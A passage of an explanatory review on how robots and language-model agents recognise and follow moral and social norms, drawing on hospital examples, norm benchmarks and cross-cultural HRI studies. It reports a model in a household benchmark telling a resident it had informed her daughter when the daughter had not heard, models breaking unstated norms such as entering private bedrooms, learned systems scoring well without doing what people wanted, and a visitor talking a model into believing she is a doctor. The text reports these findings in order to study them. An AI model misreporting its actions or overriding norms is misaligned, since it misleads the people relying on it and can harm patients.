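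The researchers also recommend that a language model not be the only system controlling a physical robot. This is a good reason to keep the lock on the medicine drawer, so that a visitor who persuades the language model that she is a doctor still needs a staff card to open it.

### The case against moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argue that nobody has given a good reason to build robots that reason morally. One common reason is that such robots are inevitable, because robots will work in hospitals and other places where moral questions arise. They reply that a machine can work in these places without reasoning morally. Another reason is that moral reasoning prevents harm, but they regard preventing harm as a matter of safety. For example, a lift door that reopens when it touches someone's hand prevents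 an injury without moral reasoning. They conclude that companies should not sell artificial moral agents until someone provides a better justification.

The argument against giving robots moral competence is strong for the current hospital robot. It carries trays along known routes, so engineers can list most of the harm it might do and prevent it with brakes, locks and a call button. The argument is weaker for a robot that can pick up almost anything and follow almost any spoken request. For example, carrying tablets to the corridor could be theft or a favour to the pharmacist, and the robot could not distinguish the two using the sensors on its arm.

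Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that hospitals should not buy such a robot, and this may be the real disagreement. But a hospital that has already put a language model in its robot cannot avoid the issue by leaving out moral competence. The robot will still respond when a visitor asks for the tablets, and its response will come from what the model learned in training.

In *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan reply to the critique, arguing that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly and that the useful question is which kind to use, where and for what purpose. On this view, a hospital could want a robot that recognises a theft and refuses to help with it, but not one that decides which patient gets the last bed.

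Sparrow raises a more fundamental objection in *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021). He argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, who has to live with the answer, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. When a nurse who has lost her own father advises Mr Hill's daughter to let him refuse treatment, her experience gives the advice weight. The same advice from the robot would lack that weight because the robot has no life experience to draw on. Sparrow concludes that engineers could give machines at best a shallow imitation of ethics.

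Sparrow's objection is a strong reason to keep robots from giving moral advice. It is a much weaker reason to object to a robot that refuses to hand over tablets, because the refusal doesn't depend on the robot's experience of life. The visitor only has to know that the ward has a rule and that the robot will follow it. The objection applies mainly to moral communication, one of Malle and Scheutz's four parts. A robot that says "You should be ashamed of yourself" claims an authority it doesn't have, but it can honestly report someone else's norm by saying "The ward doesn't allow me to move medicines."

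### Rules and roles

The most direct way to give a robot moral norms is to write rules for what it must, may and must not do in each situation. Staff can read and correct these rules, and the robot can cite the one it followed. Chen and Xie point out that rule-based systems are easy to interpret but hard to extend to new situations. Systems that learn values from people's choices and feedback handle complicated settings better, but they can also learn people's biases or find ways to score well without doing what people wanted.

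Some researchers start from roles instead. In Confucian ethics, people's obligations come largely from their relationships, such as parent and child or ruler and minister, and people become better by learning to fulfil those obligations. Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and colleagues apply this to robots in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (2020). They argue that a robot should object to an unethical request, and even rebuke the person who made it, because this helps people reflect on their conduct and develop virtues. Sparrow's argument gives reason to doubt that a robot's rebuke would have that effect, and in the experiments on refusals, people often considered harsh wording inappropriate.

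When the visitor asks for Mr Hill's tablets, a robot that follows rules would check whether anything forbids the act, while a robot that reasons from roles would consider its role towards each person involved. It is a courier for the ward staff, so it moves medicines only for them. It is a helper to visitors, so it should offer to fetch someone. It also has a duty to protect patients, which explains why the asthma attack is different. Roles thus help with the asthma attack, which the rule against giving medicines to visitors handles badly, but the hospital still has to decide which role comes first.

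A robot built around roles might be too obedient. If its role is to assist the consultant, it might carry out an order that harms a patient. The Confucian answer is that a good minister should object when a ruler is wrong. But before a robot could object, it would need to recognise that the order is wrong, which requires norms that do not depend on who gave the order.

There is little evidence on whether robots' appeals to norms or to people's roles work better. *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Ruchen Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested both, and its results suggest that appeals to roles may work better when people have first had a chance to reflect. A visitor in a hurry will not have had that chance, and will understand "Only staff may move medicines" more quickly than a reminder of what her role as a good daughter involves.

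A hospital could use roles to decide whose requests the robot follows, and rules to set limits that no role overrides. The consultant could then send the robot to fetch Mr Hill's tablets but not order it to hide a dosing error from him. For the inhaler, the hospital could write an exception that lets the drawer open once a nurse confirms the emergency over the robot's speaker.

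## How robots recognise and follow norms

A hospital can give its robot a sensible list of norms and still find that it breaks them, because the robot also has to notice when each one applies. Suppose two doctors are talking across a wide corridor, and the shortest route to the linen room runs between them. To behave well, the robot has to do five things:

1. **Notice the cues.** The doctors are facing each other and talking. A robot that detects only obstacles will find a convenient gap.
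2. **Retrieve or infer the norm.** People don't walk between others who are in conversation. The robot may recognise the conversation but not connect it with its own route.
3. **Settle conflicts.** Going round takes longer, and the ward needs its sheets. The robot may cut through anyway, or wait so long that the delivery is useless.
4. **Act.** The robot has to steer round two people who may move. If it takes four seconds to decide, it may already be between them.
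5. **Notice a violation afterwards.** If the doctors stop talking and step back, the robot should apologise and choose differently next time. A robot that records only whether the linen arrived will count the trip as a success.

If a robot does not notice the conversation, it cannot weigh the conversation against the delivery, so better judgement at the third step would not help.

### Rules, costs and trained models

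Engineers can write any norm, moral or not, as a rule that makes action A obligatory, forbidden or permissible in context C. *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020) adds an interval between 0 and 1 to record how sure the robot is of the rule. For example, "on a ward at night, speaking aloud is forbidden" might have the interval 0.6 to 0.9. The lower number is how strongly the evidence supports the rule, and the upper number is how strongly the evidence would support it if everything still unknown turned out in its favour. A rule against passing between people who are talking works only if the robot can recognise a conversation, and it would leave the robot stuck if there were no other way through.

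A norm can also be a cost. A route planner usually divides the floor into small squares and looks for the path with the lowest total cost. Eirale, Leonetti and Chiaberge (2024), in *Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning*, add a social term to the usual ones:

path cost = distance + obstacle costs + social cost

Suppose the path between the doctors is 6 metres long, the detour is 8 metres, and there are no other obstacles. If the penalty for passing through a conversation is 3, the path between the doctors totals 6 + 3 = 9 and the detour totals 8, so the robot takes the detour. In an emergency, the hospital might lower the penalty to 1. The path between the doctors then totals 7, so the robot goes through. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats context as changing the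 weight of a robot's objectives. Its example is a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than getting there.

The robot's decision changes when the penalty for going between the doctors equals the extra distance around them, which is 2 metres here. The decision also depends on how sure the robot is that they are talking. If it puts the probability at p, the expected length of the route between them, including the penalty, is 6 + 3p metres. This exceeds the 8 metres of the route around them only when p is above two thirds. A robot that is 60 per cent sure will therefore interrupt them, even though its norm is good.

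If the penalty for breaking a norm is finite, a large enough benefit can always justify breaking it. If the detour were 10 metres, the robot would go between the doctors even without an emergency. This may be reasonable when the norm is against interrupting a conversation, but not when it is against giving a visitor someone else's tablets, so a hospital would do better to make the norm about tablets a rule the robot cannot break.

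In Eirale and colleagues' system, a neural network calculated social costs from a map of people's positions and the robot's destination. It filled the gaps within a group with a virtual obstacle, and put a U-shaped one round a queue so that the robot could reach the counter only by joining at the back. On computer-generated test maps, over 95 per cent of its cost maps led to acceptable paths. The team also demonstrated the system on a physical TIAGo robot. The network often failed to recognise curved queues, and it could misclassify a group near the robot's destination as a queue. Its only information about people was their positions, so it could also misclassify two strangers waiting for a lift as people in conversation.

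A third possibility is to leave the norm implicit in a trained model. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can choose a robot's words and actions. Such models learn many norms from their training data without anyone listing them, but engineers cannot easily tell which norm a model is following or change it.

*G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score the people and objects around a robot from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more immediate dangers. Software turns the scores into penalties, which an ordinary planner uses to choose a route, so engineers can see why the robot turned. In a crowded university corridor 150 metres long, with six runs for each method, the robot took 278 seconds on average, and its supervisor never had to stop it. A system that used the same model to choose among ready-made routes took 518 seconds and had to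 be stopped 21 times in all. However, G2-Nav spent 6.9 seconds within 30 cm of an obstacle, compared with 4.4 seconds for an older method that treats people as repelling the robot.

The model took about four seconds to answer, during which the robot could travel four metres. Liao and colleagues therefore added a much faster laser-scanner check to detect sudden dangers. They also had the model give a score of −1 to people walking in the robot's direction, so that the robot follows them. This is a simple way to learn a descriptive norm, such as which side of the corridor people keep to. But if those people are taking a short cut through a ward closed to visitors, the robot may follow them in.

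### When norms conflict

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three common ways to decide between conflicting norms: prefer the more specific one, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. If the hospital robot has to announce every delivery but must not speak on the ward after ten at night, the two norms conflict when it makes a delivery there at eleven. The second norm is more specific, so under the first method the robot should stay silent.

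These three tests can give conflicting results. If the hospital requires a spoken warning with dangerous drugs, and a ward sister later bans all robot speech at night, her norm is more recent but the hospital has more authority. The designer has to decide which test takes priority. Designers also can't find every conflict by reading the list of norms. "Keep the corridor clear" and "stay with a patient who has fallen" conflict only when someone falls in the corridor.

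Another method is to give each norm a weight. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), which uses a robot vacuum cleaner as its example, explains why this is useful. A robot that chooses the plan most likely to obey all its norms cannot rank its plans when two norms conflict, because every plan has zero probability of obeying them all. With invented weights of 5 for the drug warning and 2 for silence, the robot would give the warning.

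### Norms that nobody mentions

These methods assume that the robot has already identified the relevant norm. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models can identify norms on their own. It used 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In each scene, a robot could reach an ordinary goal by following a norm or by breaking it. For example, a robot sent to a bin across the road could use the pedestrian crossing or walk straight over. The model saw the scene from the robot's viewpoint and planned the robot's actions. The test scored only those actions, so a model got no credit for writing that it would be careful.

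The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. Across 1,650 trials, the models reached the goal in 67.4 per cent but followed the unstated norm in only 24.7 per cent. In 779 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal by breaking the norm.

The researchers then repeated every scene with hints:

| Hint | Example | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
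|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Please go to the trash bin across the road" | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad reminder | "Please follow traffic rules" | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Exact rule | Use the crosswalk | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The models evidently already contained information about many of the norms they had broken, since a reminder to follow traffic rules doesn't state the rules. However, stating the exact rule did not always work. When told not to jump a queue, the models complied in only 32 per cent of trials.

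Giving models the exact rule also changed the kinds of error they made. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3 per cent of trials without a hint to 12.5 per cent with the rule. Failures to satisfy both the norm and the goal rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent, perhaps because models that had previously missed the norm now had to reconcile it with the task. These figures are rough because another language model classified the errors, and a human checker agreed with 81 per cent of its classifications in a sample.

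Without hints, the models never put a mop back after cleaning the floor and never washed a bowl after eating from it. Both norms require an action after the goal has been reached, and a trial ended when the model judged that it had finished, so the models may have stopped too early rather than failed to understand the norms. People might also disagree about whether someone has to wash a bowl straight after a meal. The models' failure to respect private bedrooms is harder to excuse. When asked to help find a friend's ball, they respected the privacy of a bedroom in 0.7 per cent of trials without a hint, but in 71.3 per cent when given the rule.

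### Describing the scene

To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help:

| Added information | Goal reached | Norm followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| A description of relevant details in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% |

In the road example, the description mentioned a visible marked crossing but not that pedestrians should use it. Descriptions like this helped almost as much as the rule itself, so the model's main difficulty seems to be the first step, picking out the detail that matters from everything in view. The general norms may have added little because the model already knew them. They may also have been the wrong norms, since the researchers did not separately check whether the search results were relevant.

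However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scene tested, so their choice of details was itself a hint. The bedroom description even included the instruction to "consider whether you should enter". A fairer test would use descriptions by people who did not know the norm. The team also trained a small model to write hints from the picture and the goal, including which norm was likely to be relevant. With these hints, Gemini followed the norm in 50.2 per cent of scenes, so software can supply some of the missing help.

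### Which mug to fetch

Norms also help people work out what others mean. Someone serving coffee who asks for "a mug" wants a clean one, while someone washing up wants a dirty one. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether language models can make such distinctions. They generated 9,000 short written scenes from 51 originals they had tried out on people. Each scene listed several objects and contained an ambiguous request.

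Twelve models chose the expected object 44 per cent of the time on average, and 70.5 per cent when the researchers listed the norms. The best of them, GPT-4.1, improved from 59.6 to 99.6 per cent. All twelve models are now old, and they received written descriptions of the mugs rather than visual input.

The average of 44 per cent also sounds worse than it is, because people found the requests ambiguous too. In the 51 original scenes, they chose only the expected object about half the time, and in about another third of their answers they chose it along with others. A sensible robot would ask a clarifying question, such as "A clean one?", but the test did not let the models do so.

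### A simulated week at home

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models in longer interactions. A vision-language model controls a household robot that can talk, search rooms, carry things and operate devices. The benchmark has 750 scored episodes over six simulated weeks. Three of the weeks test 15 social skills in different households. The other three focus on requests that affect several people, safety, and one family's rules for the Korean Lunar New Year.

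The table shows the percentage of episodes passed by the three best models and by Kimi K3, the best model with openly available weights.

| Model | All episodes | Several people | Safety | Family rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5 | 77 | 78 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0 | 71 | 79 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3 | 71 | 86 | 82 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.3 | 56 | 72 | 72 |

Models were much better at remembering facts about people than at tracking what people believed. The best models from six developers passed an average of 87.4 per cent of episodes on memory, but only 66.1 per cent of those on beliefs. If one resident throws away a rotten apple while another is out, and the second later asks the robot to fetch it, the robot has to remember what happened to the apple and realise that the second resident doesn't know. In about half of the leading models' failures on beliefs, someone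 was about to act on outdated information about where an object was, and the robot didn't correct them in time. A hospital robot would need the same skill to tell a nurse that a porter has moved the wheelchair she is going back for.

Every model did worst in the week about several people, because helping one person can wrong another. In an episode from one of the other weeks, Margaret asks the robot to leave her notebook where it is, and then Arthur asks the robot to hand it to him. To pass the episode, the robot has to leave the notebook alone, explain why, and suggest an alternative, such as Arthur reading it where it is.

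The most common safety failure was dealing with an emergency without getting help from a responsible adult in the house. In one episode, Nadia, a wheelchair user, felt shaky and dizzy and asked for something sweet while her daughter Claire was in her bedroom. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both brought Nadia an apple and called Claire, but from too far away for her to hear. Fable then told Nadia that it had told Claire. Both models had recognised that Claire should know, but they failed because they did not check that she had heard. Other failures included leaving broken glass on a counter and serving alcohol to someone whose medicine made it unsafe.

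The family's New Year rules included serving elders before children. To check that models were following these rules rather than relying on their knowledge of Korean customs, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes so that, for example, children came first. The seven models they tested had passed 57 cases with the original rules, and they passed 56 of these with the rules reversed. In the remaining case, the model repeatedly searched its memory until it ran out of calls. This is good evidence that current models can follow a stated rule even when it contradicts custom. It doesn't show how often they do so, because the researchers left out cases in which a model had failed under the original rule.

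### Stated and unstated norms

Robots follow stated rules far better than unstated ones, which can explain why models passed over 80 per cent of episodes in LUDIUS but followed norms in a quarter of trials in NormAct. In LUDIUS, the robot's instructions include the household's rules and a direction to behave as a considerate member of the household would. The robot in NormAct receives neither unless hints are added, and a broad reminder alone raised compliance there by 19 points.

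People in the simulated households also often prompt the robot with a remark, whereas a robot facing an open bedroom door gets no such prompt. When a resident says "It's arctic here", for example, the robot should turn on the heating. Models passed about 88 per cent of the episodes that tested such indirect meanings.

The comparison is limited because no model was given both tests and the household scores cover much besides norms. The newer models would probably do better on unstated norms than the three that Zhao and colleagues tested, but the household scores can't show by how much. The clearest evidence is the rise from 24.7 to 63.8 per cent within NormAct, where only the hint changed and the models and scenes stayed the same.

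A hospital should write down its norms for the robot, including those too obvious to mention to a porter, such as putting equipment back after using it. It should also mark what the robot might overlook. For example, a sign on a door that reads "Private: knock and wait" indicates both that the room is private and what the robot should do before entering.

### What simulations leave out

Neither benchmark can show that a robot would behave well on a real ward. NormAct omits sensor noise and the difficulty of physically carrying out a plan. In LUDIUS, the robot receives still panoramic images, and the simulator identifies the speaker for it. Simulated time also stops while the model processes its input, so a robot that needed ten seconds to recognise that it should not interrupt would pass the test, even though it would interrupt a real nurse.

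Simulated residents also react largely as the designers expected. In the runs of two leading models, 84 per cent of the residents' reactions came from a list written in advance. Each episode begins with a history in which the robot has behaved correctly, whereas a real nurse might have put up with three interruptions that morning and be less patient with a fourth. Simulated residents cannot show whether real people would take offence, get used to the robot or start to avoid it.

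The designers of a benchmark also decide what counts as good behaviour. In LUDIUS, the automatic judge agreed with most of the human annotators on 46 of 50 sampled scoring decisions. This supports trusting the judge to apply the criteria, but it isn't evidence that nurses or patients would choose the same criteria. G2-Nav's trials took place among real pedestrians, but they measured time, distance and stops rather than what the pedestrians thought of the robot.

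### Learning norms from other people

Dautenhahn argues that nobody can write down all of a household's habits in advance, and the same is true of a hospital ward. A new porter learns the ward's habits by watching colleagues and noticing when someone disapproves. A robot could do the same if it recognised violations, its own and other people's.

Models can often recognise a violation when the norm is specified. Abrams and colleagues describe a 2024 pilot study in which ChatGPT-4 read accounts of household tasks and judged whether someone had broken a given norm. Its accuracy ranged from 62.5 to 100 per cent, depending on the norm. The newer models in LUDIUS also adjusted their actions in about 88 per cent of episodes in which someone corrected or withdrew a request. But on a ward, a sigh may be the only sign of a violation, and the robot would have to work out what caused it.

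*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether models can learn a norm without being told it. A newcomer with its own errands to do joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café. The community has a hidden norm, such as using only a certain door or queueing in a zigzag. The researchers made their 50 norms arbitrary so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red cross appears on them, visible to everyone. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new errands without breaking the norm.

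Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its errands without violating a norm in 55.3 per cent of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 per cent. This rose to 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the norm, so its main problem was identifying the norm. People reached 88 per cent on half of the norms, but this figure counts only the best performance on each, so an average person would probably do worse.

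Models learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching people comply. At one point, GPT-5.6 Sol treated moving within six squares of a member of another group as forbidden for everyone. It kept this rule after observing others make 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only when it received a penalty itself. A hospital robot that learned in this way would have to violate the staff's norms before it could learn them.

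In experiments reported in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a group of language models shared their reasoning only with newcomers that followed a hidden norm, such as including a certain symbol in every message. Newcomers with just a memory of past conversations mostly failed to learn the norm. Those with extra software for working it out did better, but they also copied habits that the group did not enforce, even when copying carried a penalty. A robot with this tendency might learn from hospital porters to knock before entering a room, but also copy their habit of wedging fire doors open.

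Li and colleagues found less indiscriminate copying than Wynn and colleagues did. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had learned perfectly and gave everyone else in the community an irrelevant habit. The model still performed perfectly on six of the eight, and never mistook the habit for the norm. Red crosses showed it exactly who had broken the norm and when, which may explain the difference, since the group in Wynn and colleagues' experiments only replied "No response." Disapproval on a ward is usually closer to that reply than to a red cross. The norms in NormGym were also fixed, and every violation brought an immediate penalty, whereas real norms can change and people enforce them unevenly.

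Training has not yet solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose permitted actions and judge the actions of others, which raised its success rate on unfamiliar norms from 0 to 13.7 per cent. The model still learned almost nothing from watching others. Larger models might gain more from such training.

A robot can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people which norms apply. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, a Pepper robot asked its human partner in each new setting which of its actions were obligatory, forbidden or permissible, and stored the answers as rules. On a hospital ward, each question would take up a nurse's time, so the robot should ask about an action only if it is likely to need it and the rule is still uncertain. It could ask the ward sister most of these questions before it starts work there.

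## Norms across cultures

A ward sister can tell the hospital robot how her staff do things, but she can't tell it what every patient and visitor expects. A robot that stops within arm's reach may seem rude to one visitor, while one that stays farther away may seem cold to another. Designers usually attribute these differences to culture, and some try to build robots that adjust to it.

### Culture and nationality

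Broadly, a culture is the set of norms, values and habits that people pick up from a group they belong to. The group can be a nation, but also a religion, a generation, a profession or a family. In *Redefining culture in cultural robotics*, Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri object that robotics researchers mostly mean nations, which ignores subcultures, hides differences of detail, and leaves out refugees and stateless people. For example, a hospital robot's software might have one entry for India, which has hundreds of millions of Hindus and Muslims and dozens of major languages, and none for a patient who grew up in a refugee camp.

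Researchers often use nationality because it is easy to record. But people in two countries may also differ in age, schooling and experience with robots, so a difference between the countries may not come from their norms. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021) surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and found different preferences even among countries with similar cultural backgrounds.

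Even a real difference between two countries is a poor guide to what any one person prefers. Suppose people in country A like a robot to stop closer than people in country B do, by an average of half a standard deviation. If preferences follow a bell curve in both countries, a random person from A will still want more distance than a random person from B about 36 per cent of the time. In those cases, a robot that set its distance by nationality would stop closer to the person who wants more distance.

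Many of the studies are also small. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed 50 studies of culture in HRI and warned that low statistical power and a mixture of methods made the results hard to generalise. One of these studies, an experiment on distance, compared 12 Germans with 12 Arabs. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large.

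### Norms, expression and expectations

Cultures can differ in the norm itself, as when one family thinks the eldest should be greeted first and another thinks the patient should. They can also share a norm but express it differently, as when both greet the eldest first but one uses a handshake and the other a bow. People who agree on how humans should behave may still expect different things of a robot. Some may want it to bow, while others may find a bowing machine silly. A designer who confuses these differences may refine the way a robot bows when its users only want it to deliver a tray and leave.

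Personal space is a fairly clear case of a norm that differs between cultures. For *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group* (2014), Joosse and colleagues showed 181 people videos of a virtual robot approaching a group and asked how appropriate its behaviour was. Participants generally wanted the robot to keep out of people's intimate space. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than Americans did. Argentinians answered much as the Americans did, so Latin Americans' reputation for standing close would have misled a designer who relied on it.

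According to Lim and colleagues' list, only 29 of the participants were Chinese, compared with 86 Americans and 66 Argentinians. The Americans were also older, with an average age of 43, compared with 33 for the Argentinians and 30 for the Chinese. Age probably doesn't explain the whole difference in answers, since the Argentinians were nearly as young as the Chinese but answered like the Americans. None of the participants had a real robot with them.

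In *When in Rome*, Wang, Rau and colleagues (2010) had Chinese and American participants make decisions with a robot that gave recommendations either explicitly or implicitly. On a hospital ward, for example, an explicit robot might say "Take the other lift", while an implicit one might say "The other lift is often quicker at this hour." The Chinese participants changed their decisions more than the Americans did when the robot was implicit. They also had a more negative attitude to robots and therefore relied less on the robot's advice. A designer who adapted only the robot's style would still find the Chinese participants harder to persuade, though this would help protect them from poor advice.

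Work with Arabic speakers also suggests that expectations affect how people see robots. In 2014, Salem, Ziadee and Sakr had native speakers of Arabic and English in Qatar talk to a robot receptionist, and varied how politely it spoke. The Arabic speakers viewed the robot more positively and as more humanlike. Since both groups were in the same country, the study compared language communities rather than nations.

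*Interactional disparities in English and Arabic native speakers with bi-lingual robot receptionist* (Fanaswala, Browning and Sakr, 2011), an earlier field study of a receptionist that spoke both languages, found that the two groups also behaved differently towards the robot. It examined whether people accepted the robot's invitation to talk, how long they stayed, and whether letting them type Arabic in Latin letters helped. The typing question suggests that some differences may have a practical cause. If someone ends a conversation early because the keyboard is awkward, this will look like a cultural trait in a log of conversation lengths.

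A robot may need different speech settings for varieties of the same language. *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (2015) compared 48 Americans who heard English-speaking robots with 48 Lebanese who heard Arabic-speaking ones. Rhetorical skill increased a robot's credibility more in Arabic than in English. In a second experiment, with 32 people, the effect of the robot's knowledge and rhetoric depended on whether it spoke formal Arabic or the local dialect.

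### Apologies in the United States and South Korea

In *But You Shouldn't Blame Me*, Zhang and Lee (2025) made a much larger comparison, with 330 people in the United States and 368 in South Korea. Participants judged robots that had logic, semantic or syntax failures. After failing, the robot either took the blame and apologised, apologised but blamed something else, denied the failure, or made no attempt at repair.

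The failures did more damage in South Korea, where people also judged the robot's responsibility less favorably. But overall, the repairs worked about equally well in both countries. The clearest exception was syntax failures, after which Koreans responded much better to an apology that took the blame than to a denial.

Koreans did not respond better than Americans to a robot's apology that blamed something else, although Zhang and Lee had expected them to, based on research on trust between people. This is another case in which findings about human interaction did not carry over to robots, and it should make designers wary of simply programming a country's rules of etiquette into them.

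The two samples may also come from different years. Zhang's 2021 thesis, *Sorry, It Was My Fault*, reports an online experiment with the same three failures and four responses as the 2025 comparison, and 743 observations, the same number as in its American half. If the American data are that old and the Korean data are newer, some of the difference between the countries could arise because people's experience of talking machines changed a good deal in between.

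### Whether Japanese people love robots

Surveys give little support to the claim that Japanese people love robots. Journalists and roboticists often make this claim, and cite Shinto animism or friendly robots in comics as the reason. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a survey of negative attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven national groups, including 135 Japanese and 59 Americans according to Lim and colleagues. The Americans had the most positive attitude, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. However, about half of the participants came from online communities for Sony's robot dog Aibo, and the most negative group, the Mexicans, had only 21 people. The survey is decent evidence against a Japanese love of robots, but it can't be used to rank the seven nationalities.

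MacDorman and colleagues (2009) also measured attitudes indirectly. They asked staff at a Japanese and an American university to sort words and silhouettes of robots and humans as quickly as possible. People sort faster when they associate two things with each other, so the method can detect associations they might not admit to. The Japanese staff reported far more experience with robots, but both groups associated humans more strongly with pleasant things and robots more strongly with weapons. MacDorman and colleagues concluded that economics, government policy and history explain Japan's many robots better than attitudes do.

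Narrower cultural differences may still exist. Castelo and Sarvary (2022) found that Americans became less comfortable with robots as the robots looked more human, while Japanese people did not. Japanese and American participants also differed in some of their moral judgements about the runaway train. But a person can be comfortable with a robot that looks human without wanting it to serve them lunch, so the general claim that Japanese people love robots doesn't help a designer choose between a robot's possible looks and tasks.

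### A trial of a culturally adapted robot

The most ambitious attempt to build cultural knowledge into a robot was CARESSES, a project on robots for older people. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 trial in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Thirty-three residents completed it: 15 who identified as English, 15 as Indian and 3 as Japanese. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two versions of the robot Pepper or to their usual care. Residents with a robot used it in six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, and could talk to it, play games, watch videos or call relatives. The robot was autonomous, but researchers watched nearby for safety.

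The adapted robot started with information about the resident's cultural background. With an English resident, it might wave, then bring up football or the Second World War. In the second week, it began adapting to the resident's own tastes and generalising from them. For example, if a resident said they liked sumo wrestling, the robot treated other Japanese things as possible interests.

The other robot did not know the resident's background and had a smaller, general store of knowledge. It might greet an English resident with a bow and ask about Bollywood films. It also learned from the answers but did not draw the wider conclusions.

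Residents rated their emotional wellbeing from 0 to 100, and those with a robot rated its cultural competence from 0 to 28:

| Group | Residents | Wellbeing before | Wellbeing after | Competence after one week | Competence after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted robot | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
| Less adapted robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| Usual care | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 | – | – |

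Wellbeing changed significantly more favourably with the adapted robot than with usual care (p = 0.019). The difference came mostly from a 15-point fall among the ten people without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of this group may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get one. The team also compared the two groups on 12 scores. If the robot had no effect and the scores were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one significant difference. Loneliness did not change significantly in any comparison.

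The trial did not show that cultural adaptation helps, because none of the differences between the two robots were statistically significant. Some were close to significance, with p-values of around 0.06, so a larger trial might find an effect. Residents rated the less adapted robot as almost as competent as the other. The trial had three Japanese participants, so it provides almost no evidence about Japan.

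A better comparison for the adapted robot would have been one that asked residents "What do you like to talk about?" in the first minute. The less adapted robot guessed without knowing whom it was talking to, so it brought up Bollywood with English residents. If a robot that asked had done as well as the adapted one, the stored knowledge of three national cultures would have been unnecessary. Asking would also have avoided typecasting, which residents may mind more than a random error. An Indian woman who dislikes Bollywood might be amused if a robot that knows nothing about her brings it up, but less amused if it does so because she is Indian.

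### What language models know about other societies

Language models might solve the problem of stored knowledge, since their training text covers every country. The household test with the reversed New Year rules showed that current models can follow a custom when someone describes it to them, but not whether they can identify customs without such a description.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models' estimates of social norms with a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked the models to estimate the average rating for each of the 150 combinations in each society.

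| Model | Spread between societies, as a share of the spread in the survey | Average correlation with the survey |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The first column of figures shows that the models understated the differences between societies. If two societies differed by one point on some behaviour in the survey, a model would typically put the gap at about half a point. The correlations measure how well a model identifies which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. A correlation of 0.3 is weak. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a model at that level will put two random societies in the right order about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

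The weak correlations are the worse problem. A forecaster who knows little should stay close to the average. If estimates have a correlation of 0.3 with the true values, their mean squared error is smallest when they are 0.3 times as spread out as those values. Judging by these averages, the models' estimates were already more spread out than that, so simply telling a model to exaggerate cultural differences would make its estimates worse.

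The models did better on norms for kissing and flirting than on norms for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in behaviour that some find vulgar. If so, the models are least accurate about customs that seem too ordinary to write about, and those customs apply to most of what a hospital robot does.

Asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, but no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where participants had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Those answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A robot with no instructions about culture may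 therefore follow a model's imprecise idea of American manners.

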